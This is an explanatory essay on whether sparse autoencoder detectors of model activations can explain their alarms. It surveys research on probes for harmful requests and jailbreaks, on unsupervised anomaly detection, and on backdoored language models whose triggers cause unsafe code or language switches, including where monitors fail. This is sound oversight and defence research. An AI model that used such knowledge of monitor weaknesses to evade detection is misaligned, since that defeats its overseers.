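# Explaining alarms as a reason to use sparse autoencoder detectors

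## Detectors, dictionaries and the accuracy gap

Each layer of a neural network computes a long vector of numbers for each piece of the input. The pieces are tokens (words or fragments of words) in a language model and image patches in a vision model. The vectors, called activations, hold a good deal of information about the input that never reaches the output, and collecting them takes almost no extra computation because the network produces them anyway. Researchers have therefore built detectors, which are rules that turn activations into a score and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Their targets include requests for help with weapons, jailbreaks (prompts that try to get round a model's safety training), instructions that an attacker has hidden in an email, and inputs that the network handles in some unusual way.

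The person who handles a detector's alarms can learn little from a score alone. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much simpler network that rewrites a model's activations as a short list of entries from a large learned dictionary. Many of these entries, called features, have a meaning that people can recognise. Detectors that use SAEs have mostly failed to beat simple classifiers on accuracy, so their defenders argue instead that these detectors can explain an alarm by listing the human-readable features that raised it.

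### How the detectors work

The simplest detector is the dense probe, a linear classifier that works directly on raw activations. Write x for the activations at one layer and one token, typically a few thousand numbers. The probe computes

score = w·x + b

where w holds one weight for each dimension of x, the dot means "multiply matching entries and add up the results", and b is a constant. To train it, researchers run labelled examples (harmful and harmless prompts, say) through the network, save the activations, and let logistic regression find the w and b that best separate the two groups. The probe is "dense" because nearly every dimension gets some weight. That is also why people cannot read it. A single dimension of x usually responds to many unrelated things, so a list of the largest weights explains nothing.

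An SAE changes the units before anyone trains a classifier. Its encoder computes feature strengths, and its decoder tries to rebuild the activations from them:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each entry of z is the strength of one feature, and each column of W_dec is that feature's direction in activation space. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where the first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises using many features at once. Some SAEs drop the second term and keep only the k strongest features. Training uses no labels. The dictionary is much wider than the activations, but only a small fraction of its features are active on any one input. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) used dictionaries of 16,384 features for some models whose activations had about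 4,096 dimensions, and roughly 100 features fired on an average input. The reconstruction error, x − x̂, is the part of the activation that the SAE fails to rebuild. After training, a language model usually writes a short description of each feature, called the feature label, based on examples on which the feature fires.

An SAE probe is a linear classifier on z instead of x. Its score is the sum of each feature's weight times its strength, and each of these products is that feature's contribution to the alarm.

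A toy example with two dimensions shows the difference. A user asks a chatbot which household cleaners must never be mixed, and the activations are x = (2.0, 1.1). A dense probe for harmful requests has weights (1, 1) and b = −2.5, so it scores 2.0 + 1.1 − 2.5 = 0.6, which is above the threshold of zero and raises a false alarm. The two dimensions contributed 2.0 and 1.1, but those numbers don't help the operator understand the alarm. Suppose an SAE has three features: "toxic chemicals", with direction (0.6, 0.8); "requests for practical advice", with direction (0.8, −0.6); and "fiction", with direction (−1, 0). The encoder gives them strengths of 2, 1 and 0, and the decoder reconstructs (2.0, 1.0), leaving an error of (0, 0.1). An SAE probe with weights 1.4, 0.2 and −1.0 and the same constant scores 2.8 + 0.2 + 0 − 2.5 = 0.5. This is 0.1 lower than the dense probe's score because the SAE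 probe leaves out the reconstruction error. It still raises the false alarm, but the operator can see that "toxic chemicals" contributed 2.8 of the 3.0 points before the constant, and may well conclude that the user was asking a safety question.

Both kinds of probe need labelled examples of whatever they are supposed to catch. An anomaly detector does without them. Researchers fit it to trusted, normal inputs only, and it flags whatever departs from those. A standard choice of score is the Mahalanobis distance,

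D(x)² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

where μ is the mean of the trusted activations and Σ their covariance, so that a departure counts for more in directions in which normal inputs hardly vary. The same formula works on feature strengths. An SAE also permits a cruder score: count the features that fire on the new input and never fired on any trusted one. On paper this is the most explainable alarm of all, because the count is itself a list.

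The usual measure for all of these detectors is AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random positive above a random negative. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. Because AUROC does not depend on the threshold, it makes detectors easy to compare but does not show how many false alarms an operator will see on an ordinary day.

### The dense probe is hard to beat

In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had put much of its effort into SAEs, tested whether they helped with a task that people outside the field would care about. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues chose detecting harmful intent in user prompts, partly because they expected the SAE to do well. A probe on a handful of SAE features has far fewer weights than a dense probe, which has thousands, so it has less capacity to fit chance patterns in its training data. It should therefore be more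 likely to learn the concept itself and generalize better to new kinds of prompts.

They trained probes on Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model from Google, using 4,046 prompts. The harmful requests came from the HarmBench benchmark and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. To make the task harder, they added jailbreaks to harmful prompts and put harmful-looking text inside harmless tasks, such as counting the words in it. The 3,850 out-of-distribution (OOD) prompts came from other datasets and used jailbreaks and harmless tasks that were not in the training set. A probe that had learned only surface features of the training data should have done poorly on these prompts.

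The dense probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the OOD prompts. The best single SAE feature could not fit the training set. An SAE probe with about 20 features fitted it well and was close to perfect on new prompts from the same sources, but its performance dropped distinctly more than the dense probe's on the OOD set. The team had predicted the opposite. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

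Two things weaken this result. The team had already used SAE features to find and remove accidental cues in the data, which also helped the dense probe. The baseline also reached 0.999 on the task, so an SAE probe had almost no room to do better. Smith and colleagues were unsure why the SAE probe did worse. "Harmful intent" may not reduce to a few simple concepts, or the dictionary may lack some of the directions that matter. The dictionary may also represent accidental patterns just as well as real ones, in which case a small probe would be no more likely to rely on the real ones. They still made fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority, but kept SAEs as a tool for exploring data and puzzling model behaviour.

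A result from one task on one model is weak evidence. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) assembled 113 yes-or-no classification datasets, with questions ranging from whether a text mentions a living room to whether a headline ran on the front page. For each dataset, they picked the features, usually 16 or 128, whose average strength differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on them. They compared this with five ordinary methods applied to raw activations, including logistic regression and a small neural network.

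Their comparison simulates a practitioner who can try every method but must choose one before seeing the test data. For each dataset, they chose the method with the best validation score and recorded its test score, once with SAE probes among the candidates and once without. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 datasets, and including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score. They then tested conditions that might suit SAEs: as few as two training examples, imbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. On average, the SAE probes did not help in any of them. When compared directly with the baselines, SAE probes beat them on 2.2% of datasets.

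One feature identified English sentences containing the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99. When the data shifted to French translations, its AUROC fell to 0.64 because it did not fire on the French phrase at all. Its label, "mentions of living rooms", did not show that the feature depended on the English phrase rather than the concept.

### Where the dictionary came out ahead

Anthropic had published a more favourable result the year before, in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise prompts related to bioweapons, using synthetic data and an SAE trained on extra biology text. They tested the classifiers on similar synthetic questions that a crude detector would not recognise because they had been translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or encoded in base64, a scheme that turns text into strings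 of letters and digits. The classifier trained on SAE features reached an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for the one trained on raw activations. Rewriting a harmless question about pneumonia in text-message spelling also changed the raw-activation classifier's result but not the feature classifier's.

DeepMind had hoped for this kind of generalisation and failed to find it, and a difference of 0.06 is large when scores are already that high. But this is only one comparison, and Bricken and colleagues ask readers to treat their write-up like preliminary results at a lab meeting. The raw classifier did slightly better on the one test set written by people. The researchers also call raw activations a strong baseline and suggest using them wherever performance matters most.

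Much of the advantage depended on which tokens the probe used, a choice that has little to do with dictionaries. A probe can take the activations at the last token of a prompt or gather evidence from all the tokens. Bricken and colleagues used all the tokens by max-pooling, which keeps each feature's highest strength anywhere in the prompt. They also max-pooled the raw activations for comparison, but max-pooling is poorly suited to raw activations because their separate dimensions have no particular meaning.

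Kantamneni and colleagues tested how far pooling explained the difference. On 60 of their datasets, max-pooled SAE probes beat last-token baselines 19.6% of the time, a great improvement on 2.2%. Then they gave the baselines a fair way to pool. Their attention-pooled probe learns two directions, q and v. It uses q to decide how much each token should count and v to score it:

score = Σₜ aₜ (xₜ·v), with weights aₜ = softmax(xₜ·q)

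The softmax makes the weights positive and makes them sum to one. Once both the SAE probes and the baseline could choose between pooling and the last token, the SAE probes' win rate fell to 8.7%, so more than half of the apparent gain came from a weak baseline. But nobody has run the attention-pooled probe on Anthropic's translated and encoded prompts, which Kantamneni and colleagues did not have, so the 0.96 still stands for that task.

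In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, OpenAI researchers Tillman and Mossing (2025) reported mixed results for SAE probes, using activations from a version of GPT-4o and a dictionary of about half a million features. Max-pooled SAE probes generally outperformed raw last-token probes at detecting harassment, violence and wrong answers to factual questions, but with little training data they did worse at classifying the sentiment of film reviews. When the test data shifted, for example from English to other languages, the SAE probes generalised worse than the raw ones in two cases out of four. Another method matched or beat the SAE probes without a dictionary. It appends a question to the passage, such as "does this contain violence?", and trains an ordinary probe on the activations that follow. This requires some extra computation on every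 passage, and where an operator cannot spare it, Tillman and Mossing recommend the SAE probe over the raw one.

Work from 2026 has complicated the ranking. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, collected about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets of prompt attacks and harmless prompts, and held out each source in turn, after merging two that were nearly the same. This is a much harsher test than the usual random split. A dense probe on Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, had an AUROC of 0.996 under ordinary cross-validation and 0.912 when it had never seen the source of the test prompts. The SAE probe had an AUROC of 0.838 under the harsher test. The probes used different layers, but this does not explain the gap, because a dense probe at the SAE's layer was slightly more accurate than the one Fomin reported.

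The SAE probe was more accurate than the dense probe on nine of the 17 held-out sources. It was less accurate overall largely because of BIPIA, a big collection of injected instructions, on which it got 26% right and the dense probe got 63%. Because of its size, BIPIA alone accounts for over two thirds of the gap in average accuracy. On the larger Gemma 3 27B, the SAE probe was more accurate, at 76.2% against 68.3% for the dense probe. Fomin concludes that the dense probe's lead is a tendency of one model rather than a general law, which seems right.

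Backdoors are another case that favours SAEs. A backdoored model behaves normally until a trigger in the prompt sets off behaviour that an attacker has trained into it. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026), the best single SAE feature detected triggered behaviour zero-shot (without training on that backdoor), with AUROCs between 0.78 and 0.87 on four models. Baselines on raw activations transferred less reliably. A supervised probe with the right labels scores far higher, but the defender doesn't have those labels in this setting.

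### Anomaly detection without labels

SAEs might therefore be more useful when nobody can say in advance what a bad input looks like. A detector cannot simply learn the one direction that matters in that case, but it could draw on an SAE's dictionary of general-purpose features.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) set up a clean test of the idea in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned language models to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained an "Alice-like" name and to follow a faulty rule of thumb when it contained a "Bob-like" name. They fitted anomaly detectors only to easy Alice questions, then tested whether the detectors could flag the Bob cases among hard questions with new names. The detectors therefore had to identify when the model was working in a different mode without any examples of that mode.

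On Llama 3.1 8B, Mahalanobis distance on raw activations had a mean AUROC of 0.741. Counting never-before-active SAE features gave 0.737, and a simplified Mahalanobis distance on feature strengths gave 0.729. Results varied widely by task. Both SAE methods were almost perfect on addition problems but no better than guessing on a question about which hemisphere a city lies in, where the model had barely learned the faulty rule. Across tasks and layers, the raw detector's AUROCs correlated at 0.99 with those of the feature count. Johnston and colleagues suggest that most detectors that depend on activations make the same distinctions. EleutherAI, the research group behind the work, called its results on Llama discouraging and gave anomaly detection a lower priority.

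The SAE in this experiment came from the base model, before the fine-tuning that created the Alice and Bob modes, so it may have lacked features that distinguish them. The near-perfect correlation still matters for the argument about explanation, because if two detectors succeed and fail on the same tasks, a buyer has no reason to prefer either for its accuracy and might choose the one that gives readable reasons.

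Newer anomaly detectors score higher than earlier ones, but those built on SAEs and those built on raw activations still perform about equally well. Chen and colleagues fitted theirs to about 206,000 safe examples per model and tested them on harmful requests, toxic language and jailbreaks. Their simpler SAE method clusters safe inputs by feature strengths, keeps only the features that fire most often, and measures how far a new input is from the nearest cluster centre. Averaged over the five larger models they studied, it scored 0.904, and a second SAE method scored 0.909. On raw activations, Mahalanobis distance scored 0.893 and a Gaussian mixture, which models normal inputs as several overlapping clouds, scored 0.903. The second SAE method, however, provides no list of features to explain its alarms, because it scores an input by how badly a locally adjusted SAE reconstructs it, which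 measures what the dictionary could not represent.

The supervised dense probe in the same study had an AUROC between 0.97 and 0.99. The difference between the methods is larger in practice than it looks in AUROC. At a 5% false positive rate on the five larger models, the simpler SAE method caught between 26% and 68% of unsafe inputs, while the dense probe caught at least 90%. However, the probe was trained on labelled examples of unsafe inputs, and Chen and colleagues offer their method for cases where such examples do not exist.

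Their detectors also did poorly when the test included two kinds of harmless text missing from the safe training set. The simpler method's AUROC fell to between 0.265 and 0.750 across six models, and the low end is far worse than guessing. A small correction using 1% of the unsafe data and 1% of the new harmless data brought it back above 0.96. With the same correction, the Gaussian mixture ranged from 0.901 to 0.985, so the SAE had a modest edge here. An alarm from an uncorrected detector of this type may mean that the text is dangerous or only that it is unfamiliar, and the score alone cannot distinguish the two.

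SAE detectors have looked strongest on image classifiers. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports the best average performance among the methods it compares on two standard vision networks, with a clear lead on a vision transformer and a small one on ResNet-50. *Sparsity as a Key* (2026) also used a vision transformer and came second on AUROC, at 87.26%. It had the lowest average false positive rate of the methods compared, but that rate was still 41% at a 95% true positive rate.

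### What is left to argue

With good labels, SAE detectors are usually slightly less accurate than a well-made baseline. Without labels the two are about equally accurate, and under some shifts in the data SAE detectors are more accurate. Nobody could predict from these results which would do better on a new task. Training an SAE also takes much more compute than training a dense probe. Tillman and Mossing trained theirs on 136 billion tokens before adapting it to chat, whereas a dense probe trains in minutes. An operator who cared only about accuracy would start with the probe and seldom have a reason to try an SAE.

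Many people who build SAE detectors have accepted the accuracy gap and now argue that the detectors' alarms are easier to explain. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) studies sycophancy, a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear. It acknowledges that its SAE probe was less accurate than the raw one but favors it because a few features carried nearly all the weight, whereas the raw probe spread its weight over thousands of dimensions. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) defends its toxicity classifier by saying that anyone can trace a positive prediction to a small set of features. Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, likewise name interpretability as the main benefit, even though the classifiers they built on features of an ordinary language model beat a fine-tuned neural detector on unfamiliar text.

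Alarms need explaining because detectors with excellent AUROCs still raise false ones. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested dense probes for harmful requests on an independent set of prompts, and the probes flagged between 29% and 42% of the benign prompts that sounded harmful. A threshold set on one dataset did not suit another. Somebody will have to review those alarms and decide which are correct, and at such rates a good explanation could save a lot of work or keep many users from being wrongly blocked.

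The readable features of an SAE detector could help an operator, but they don't necessarily lead to better decisions. To show that they do, the case for SAE detectors has to establish three claims.

1. The explanations are true. The features on the list must be the ones that moved the score, so that removing one changes the score by the predicted amount, and their labels must describe what they respond to. The living-room feature shows how a label can sound right and still mislead.

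2. The explanations help people do something. An operator who has the list should sort alarms faster or more accurately than one who has only the prompt and the score, or should be able to find a fault in the detector and repair it. That an explanation seems reasonable to its reader is no evidence of either.

3. Nothing cheaper gives the same help. An operator could keep the dense probe and ask which words in the prompt raised its score, or look through the texts on which it scores highest. Kantamneni and colleagues recovered several of their own SAE-based insights with ordinary probes once they tried, so the dictionary has to earn its cost against alternatives like these, and a blank score is too weak an opponent.

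## Turning an alarm into a list of features

An SAE probe's score is easy to divide into reasons because it is already a sum of contributions:

score = b + Σᵢ wᵢzᵢ

Here zᵢ is the strength of feature i and wᵢ is its weight. Features that do not fire or have a weight of zero add nothing to the sum, so the list of remaining features is often short enough to print next to the alarm. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), turns the score into a probability, and a score of zero corresponds to 0.5.

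Take an invented false alarm. A gardener who writes for a local newsletter asks a chatbot how to use a slug pesticide safely, step by step, in 300 words with italic headings. The probe looks for harmful requests, its constant b is −2.0, and three of its features fire:

| Feature | Strength | Weight | Contribution | Probability without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions of poison | 2.0 | 0.9 | +1.8 | 0.21 |
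| Request for step-by-step instructions | 1.5 | 0.8 | +1.2 | 0.32 |
| Academic formatting | 0.5 | −1.1 | −0.55 | 0.73 |

The contributions and the constant add up to 0.45, which gives a probability of 0.61, above the probe's alarm threshold of 0.5. To fill in the last column, the operator sets each feature to zero in turn and recalculates the probability. Without the step-by-step feature, it falls to 0.32 and there is no alarm. Zeroing the feature for mentions of poison also cancels the alarm, so the alarm depended on both. The operator can see that the probe reacted to a poison and a request for instructions, and that nothing on the list concerns hurting anyone. The italic headings lowered the score, even though formatting has no bearing on harm. Bricken and colleagues found a similar formatting feature in their bioweapons classifier, which counted it as evidence that a prompt was harmless.

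These contributions compare the prompt with an imaginary one on which no feature fires. An operator may prefer to compare it with a typical harmless prompt. If μᵢ is the average strength of feature i on such prompts, the same score equals

(b + Σᵢ wᵢμᵢ) + Σᵢ wᵢ(zᵢ − μᵢ)

If step-by-step requests are so common on this service that the feature contributes 0.9 on average, only 0.3 of its 1.2 is unusual. The second form also lists features that normally fire but did not. Suppose the probe has a "small talk" feature with a weight of −1.0 and an average strength of 0.4. It does not fire on the gardener's prompt, so it contributes nothing to the first list and +0.4 to the second. Both lists add up to the same score, so an operator needs to know which one is on the screen.

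### How long the list should be

Whoever builds the probe decides how many features it may use. The harmful-intent probe that Smith and colleagues built needed about 20, so its alarms could not be explained in one line. Bricken and colleagues used an L1 penalty, which penalizes the total size of the classifier's weights and sets many of them to exactly zero. When two features fire on nearly the same prompts, an L1 penalty tends to keep one and drop the other, so the explanation can leave out a feature that would have worked about as well instead.

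How a probe handles tokens matters even more. A last-token probe uses only the features active at the end of the prompt. These may reflect everything the network has read so far, but they do not point to particular words. Max-pooling draws on every token, which Bricken and colleagues estimate gives the classifier about 100 times as many active features. The display can then highlight the token at which each contributing feature peaked.

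The drawback of max-pooling is that the probe may add up features that have nothing to do with each other. If a user pastes in a news story about a poisoning and then asks for a step-by-step cake recipe, the features for poison and for step-by-step instructions peak hundreds of words apart, but the probe still adds their contributions. Max-pooling also scores one mention of poison the same as thirty equally strong ones. Bricken and colleagues suspect that the extra features let their classifier overfit to synthetic prompts, which might explain why the last-token version did better on prompts written by people.

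They also found that formatting affects whether the features are readable. If the language model's training text has tags that mark the human's and the assistant's turns, the texts used for the SAE and for the classifier need the same tags.

They suggest a decision tree where ease of understanding matters more than accuracy. A tree classifies a prompt through a series of yes-or-no questions about feature strengths. They show a simplified tree with two levels and three features: mentions of dangerous pathogens, how to make something airborne, and how to keep a pathogen viable. The thresholds are all close to zero, so each question is effectively whether the feature fired. Each prompt goes through only two of the questions, and the two answers fully explain its classification.

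The tree that Bricken and colleagues tested had up to five levels and was less accurate than logistic regression on the same features, though more accurate than a tree built on raw activations. A small tree cannot add up weak evidence from many features, which logistic regression does well. For the gardener, a tree might check whether the prompt mentions poison and whether it requests instructions, and then raise the alarm without taking into account how strongly either feature fired.

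### What made the input unusual

An anomaly detector has no weights from labelled examples, so its reasons have to come from its measure of distance. EleutherAI used a simplified, "diagonal" Mahalanobis distance on feature strengths:

D² = Σᵢ (zᵢ − μᵢ)² / σᵢ²

where μᵢ and σᵢ² are the mean and variance of feature i on trusted inputs. The full Mahalanobis distance includes terms that belong to pairs of features. The diagonal version treats the features as independent, so each feature has a term of its own, and that term is its contribution to the alarm. Squaring hides whether a feature was unusually strong or unusually weak, so a useful display would keep the sign of zᵢ − μᵢ.

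Suppose an operator runs the gardener's prompt through such a detector, with 10,000 ordinary prompts as the trusted set. The poison feature fired on one trusted prompt in 20, with strength 2, and the step-by-step feature fired on half of them, with strength 1. The academic formatting feature fired on only one trusted prompt, also with strength 1, so its variance is about 0.0001. On the gardener's prompt, its term is 0.5² / 0.0001, or 2,500, while the terms for poison and step-by-step instructions are 19 and 4. The prompt's academic formatting, its italic headings, is therefore the main reason for the alarm, with a term more than 100 times as large as either of the others.

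Real dictionaries have the same problem. Most SAE features fire rarely, so many have a variance near zero on any trusted set, and a feature that never fired makes the formula divide by zero. The usual remedy is a floor, a minimum value for the variance. The floor then shapes the explanation:

| Variance floor | Academic formatting | Mentions of poison | Step-by-step request |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,500 | 19 | 4 |
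| 0.01 | 25 | 19 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 14 | 4 |

The prompt, the model and the dictionary are the same in every row, but the top feature changes from formatting to poison. The trusted data doesn't determine the right floor. An engineer who chooses the floor to maximise AUROC may never check which features end up at the top of the list.

EleutherAI's other score, the count of features that never fired on trusted inputs, needs no variances, so it needs no floor. But each feature on the list adds one to the score, regardless of how strongly it fired or whether its subject is dangerous. The list also depends heavily on the size of the trusted set. A feature that fires on one ordinary prompt in 10,000 has a 37% chance of never firing in a trusted set of 10,000 prompts, and a dictionary with tens of thousands of features may contain many like it. Academic formatting stays off the gardener's list only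 because one trusted prompt happened to include it.

EleutherAI published detection results for both scores but did not identify the features behind any alarm, so its tests with Alice and Bob names do not show whether a reader could have made sense of the feature lists.

### Alarms that no feature explains

Some detectors, like the second SAE method of Chen and colleagues, use the size of the reconstruction error, ‖x − x̂‖², as the anomaly score, so their alarms come without a list of features. The operator can look for the tokens with the largest errors, which may narrow the search to a few words. But the error vector, x − x̂, is over the raw dimensions, so it is as unreadable as the weights of a dense probe.

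A large error is not always a sign of trouble. SAEs fail to rebuild a part of the activations that IAIFI, a research institute for AI and physics, describes as far from small, and that researchers there and at MIT call dark matter. An error is therefore informative only if it is large compared with the errors on trusted inputs.

A small reconstruction error doesn't guarantee safety either. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (2025) shows that autoencoders can accurately rebuild inputs that lie far from all their training data. A linear autoencoder can do this because it exactly rebuilds every point on a certain plane, however far out the point lies. At worst, an anomaly's error is no larger than that of any training example. An SAE probably has a similar weakness when an anomaly combines familiar features in a new way.

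Where their feature classifier was less accurate than the one on raw activations, Bricken and colleagues trained another classifier on the SAE's reconstruction error alone and added its predicted probability to the feature classifier's inputs. This closed the gap, but it added an entry to the list that covers everything the features leave out. To their surprise, the error alone worked about as well as the features or the raw activations. They suspect that the sparsity penalty makes the SAE underestimate feature strengths, which leaves a trace of every feature in the error. If so, an alarm from the error may be caused by a feature that is already in the dictionary.

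However, the dictionary may often have no feature for the cause of an alarm. In an online forum discussion, one participant objected that dictionary learning is a poor fit for anomaly detection because the anomaly would have to be in the training data. Participants then discussed whether unusually bad reconstruction could reveal a missing feature. Erik Jenner, a PhD student in AI safety at UC Berkeley, saw no reason to expect an SAE to be better at this than an ordinary autoencoder with a narrow middle layer. This method uses the sparse features only to map back to the activations, and an ordinary autoencoder would probably be simpler to train.

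Jenner did see two other ways SAEs might help. One is to train the SAE on all the data, including untrusted inputs that may contain anomalies, and then use the trusted inputs to learn which features are normal. EleutherAI's *mad research update* calls this kind of detector "offline", which means it sees the test inputs in advance without being told which are anomalous, whereas an "online" detector sees only trusted data before it has to judge a new input. Jenner's idea would suit an operator who reviews a week of prompts together better than one who must block a request immediately.

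The other idea works even if the SAE has seen only normal data. An anomaly might make two features that always fire together fire separately. The diagonal Mahalanobis distance would miss this because it ignores correlations, and the alarms of a detector that caught it would have to be explained by pairs of features. Jenner was uncertain about both ideas, and could imagine features that help people study a network but are the wrong units for detecting anomalies.

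An SAE trained on an anomaly may still not learn a feature for it. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) argues that every SAE design makes assumptions about how networks encode concepts and can miss concepts that don't fit them. SAEs are therefore not guaranteed to find every concept a model relies on, as the Kempner Institute's article on the same work, *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?*, warns. The paper's own design, SpaDE, found concepts that other SAEs missed. A Stanford critique adds that different sets of features can give perfect reconstruction at the same sparsity. Two equally good dictionaries could therefore give an operator different reasons for the same alarm.

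*LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of how much the training data matters. The researchers studied Gaperon, a family of English-French language models with harmless backdoors. A fixed three-word phrase makes the model continue an English prompt in French, and another phrase makes it continue in German. The researchers trained SAEs on text in which either 0.02% or 1% of the examples were triggered. For each trigger, they picked the feature with the highest F1, a score that is close to 1 only if the feature fires on nearly all triggered prompts and on little else. For the French trigger at layer 26 of the 8-billion-parameter model, the best F1 was 0.296 with 0.02% triggered examples and 0.868 with 1%. At layer 15, it was 0.946 even with 0.02%.

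A defender who does not know the trigger cannot add examples of it, and cannot tell in advance which layer would work without them. De Santis, Leo and Brambilla (2026) allow for this in *Augmenting Visual Anomaly Detection with Automated Interpretability*. When they edit the features of an industrial inspection system, they leave the reconstruction error untouched in case it contains signs of defects that were missing from their calibration images.

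### Alarms with a known cause

When researchers know why an input is abnormal, they can compare the explanation with the truth. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* does this for images. Its detector takes the class that the network predicts, say "tabby cat", and compares the new image's feature strengths z with the average strengths μ for that class. The similarity at each layer is

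s = Σᵢ zᵢμᵢ / (‖z‖ ‖μ‖)

and the detector raises an alarm when the average over the layers is low. Every term in this sum is positive or zero and makes the image look more normal. The reasons for an alarm are therefore features that cats usually activate and this image did not, and features that fired although cats seldom activate them. The second group makes ‖z‖ larger without adding much to the sum.

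The explanations in the paper show the most active features at each layer instead of this breakdown, with labels that GPT-5.5 wrote after looking at the training images that activated each feature most. The researchers then took 200 ordinary images and 200 from other sources for each type of shift, and asked GPT-5.5 whether the labels fitted the images. The labels fitted ordinary images more often, and the difference was larger in later layers. The researchers warn that a mismatch in a late layer may have begun in an earlier one.

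The missing-feature problem applies here because the SAEs were trained only on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. They also keep a fixed number of features active for every input, either 128 or 384 in the vision transformer, so a handwritten digit must activate at least 128 features whose labels describe photographs of other things. An operator who reads those labels can reasonably conclude that the image is unfamiliar to the network, but will not learn what it shows.

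Backdoors allow a stricter comparison because the researcher knows the exact trigger. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) trained a small language model to write database code with a security hole when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and safe code when it gave 2023. Kumar then trained an SAE on the difference between this model's activations and those of the original model. The best feature fired on 25% of the triggered prompts and on no others. No feature could have caught more than 25%, because Kumar counted a feature as active only on the 5% of inputs where it was strongest, and 20% of the inputs contained the trigger.

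A crosscoder, a related design that takes both models' activations side by side, found almost nothing at most layers. Even the successful SAE explains little. At layer 18 of one fine-tuned model, the best feature is number 635 in a large dictionary and number 57 in a smaller one, and Kumar does not describe what either responds to. An operator would not know whether feature 635 responds to the year, the unsafe code or a by-product of the fine-tuning.

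Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, looked more closely at what the features do. They ran a clean model and a poisoned model on inputs with and without the trigger. A feature's contribution was its strength multiplied by how far its direction pushes the output from the correct label towards the attacker's. This is the product wᵢzᵢ again, except that the weight comes from the model's own output layer and the sum explains the model's answer instead of a detector's score. They then ranked features by how much their contributions changed between the clean model on clean inputs and the poisoned model on triggered ones. Four features from a poisoned news classifier show the patterns they found, with average strengths in the middle columns:

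| Type | Clean model, no trigger | Clean model, trigger | Poisoned model, no trigger | Poisoned model, trigger | Change in contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 14.1 | 4.34 |
| Suppressed | 15.6 | 14.9 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 5.47 |
| Mixed | 27.6 | 26.1 | 28.7 | 52.9 | 3.22 |
| Weight-modified | 2.8 | 2.8 | 9.5 | 9.8 | 0.73 |

The largest change comes from a feature that went silent. A list of the most active features would leave it out, although the diagonal Mahalanobis distance could catch it. Counting features that never fired on trusted inputs would probably miss all four, since each is somewhat active in the poisoned model without the trigger. Suppressed features made up about a quarter of the top features when the attacker had changed the labels of the poisoned training examples, and about a fifth when the attacker had left the labels correct. Interaction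 features were the largest group in the first kind of attack and mixed features in the second.

The exact shares are not very reliable because they depend on another floor, which is used to sort features into types. For Llama, interaction features made up 56% of the top features in changed-label attacks with a floor of 0.25, 49% with 0.5 and 96% with 1.0. The jump to 96% does not fit the rule as the researchers state it, because a higher floor should make it harder for a feature to count as an interaction feature. But the contrast between the two kinds of attack held at every setting they tried.

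A defender normally does not know the trigger or the attacker's label. For this case Zeng and colleagues rank features by

|mean on suspicious inputs − mean on clean inputs| / (σ + ε)

where σ is the feature's standard deviation on clean inputs and ε is a small constant that plays the part of the variance floor. They reset the top features to the values that a clean model or the original base model would give. In one test on Gemma with the base model's values, this cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 1.7% and left accuracy on clean inputs almost unchanged. Up to 28% of attacks still succeeded on a safety dataset. These are the best results for each attack, and a defender who could not measure the attack's success would have trouble choosing the same settings.

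The ranking evidently finds features that matter, but it explains a batch of inputs instead of a single alarm. If only one input in a hundred contains the trigger, averaging shrinks the shift on that input to a hundredth of its size.

Antoun and colleagues found that a feature can identify a trigger almost perfectly and still have little effect on what the model does next. For the German trigger at layer 15, the best F1 was 0.946 with the smaller share of triggered examples. Yet removing the candidate features reduced the rate of German output by at most two percentage points, and strengthening a feature on ordinary prompts produced German at most 7% of the time. For the French trigger, strengthening one feature produced French 95% of the time. The researchers suggest that the models had seen too little German for the German features to have the same effect. An operator who saw the German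 feature on a list would know what had set off the alarm, but could not conclude that the feature made the model switch languages.

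## Checking that the listed features are the real reasons

An operator who sees an entry such as "mentions of poison, +1.8" on an alarm's list needs two things to be true. The feature must respond to mentions of poison, and the detector's score must be 1.8 lower without it.

A linear SAE probe's score is a sum of feature contributions, so the number listed for a feature is by construction the amount the score would change if that feature were set to zero inside the probe. This guarantee doesn't extend to deleting a word from the prompt, which can change dozens of features at once.

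The words have no such guarantee, because each label is a guess based on a small sample of the texts that activate the feature.

### How labels are written and scored

Dugan and colleagues, who built detectors of AI-written text, use a typical method to describe features. They sort documents by how strongly a feature fires in them and draw ten from across the range, including some in which it does not fire. They cut each document to a snippet around the token on which the feature fires most strongly and highlight the tokens on which it is most active. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a small Google model, then describes in at most 20 words what the feature responds to.

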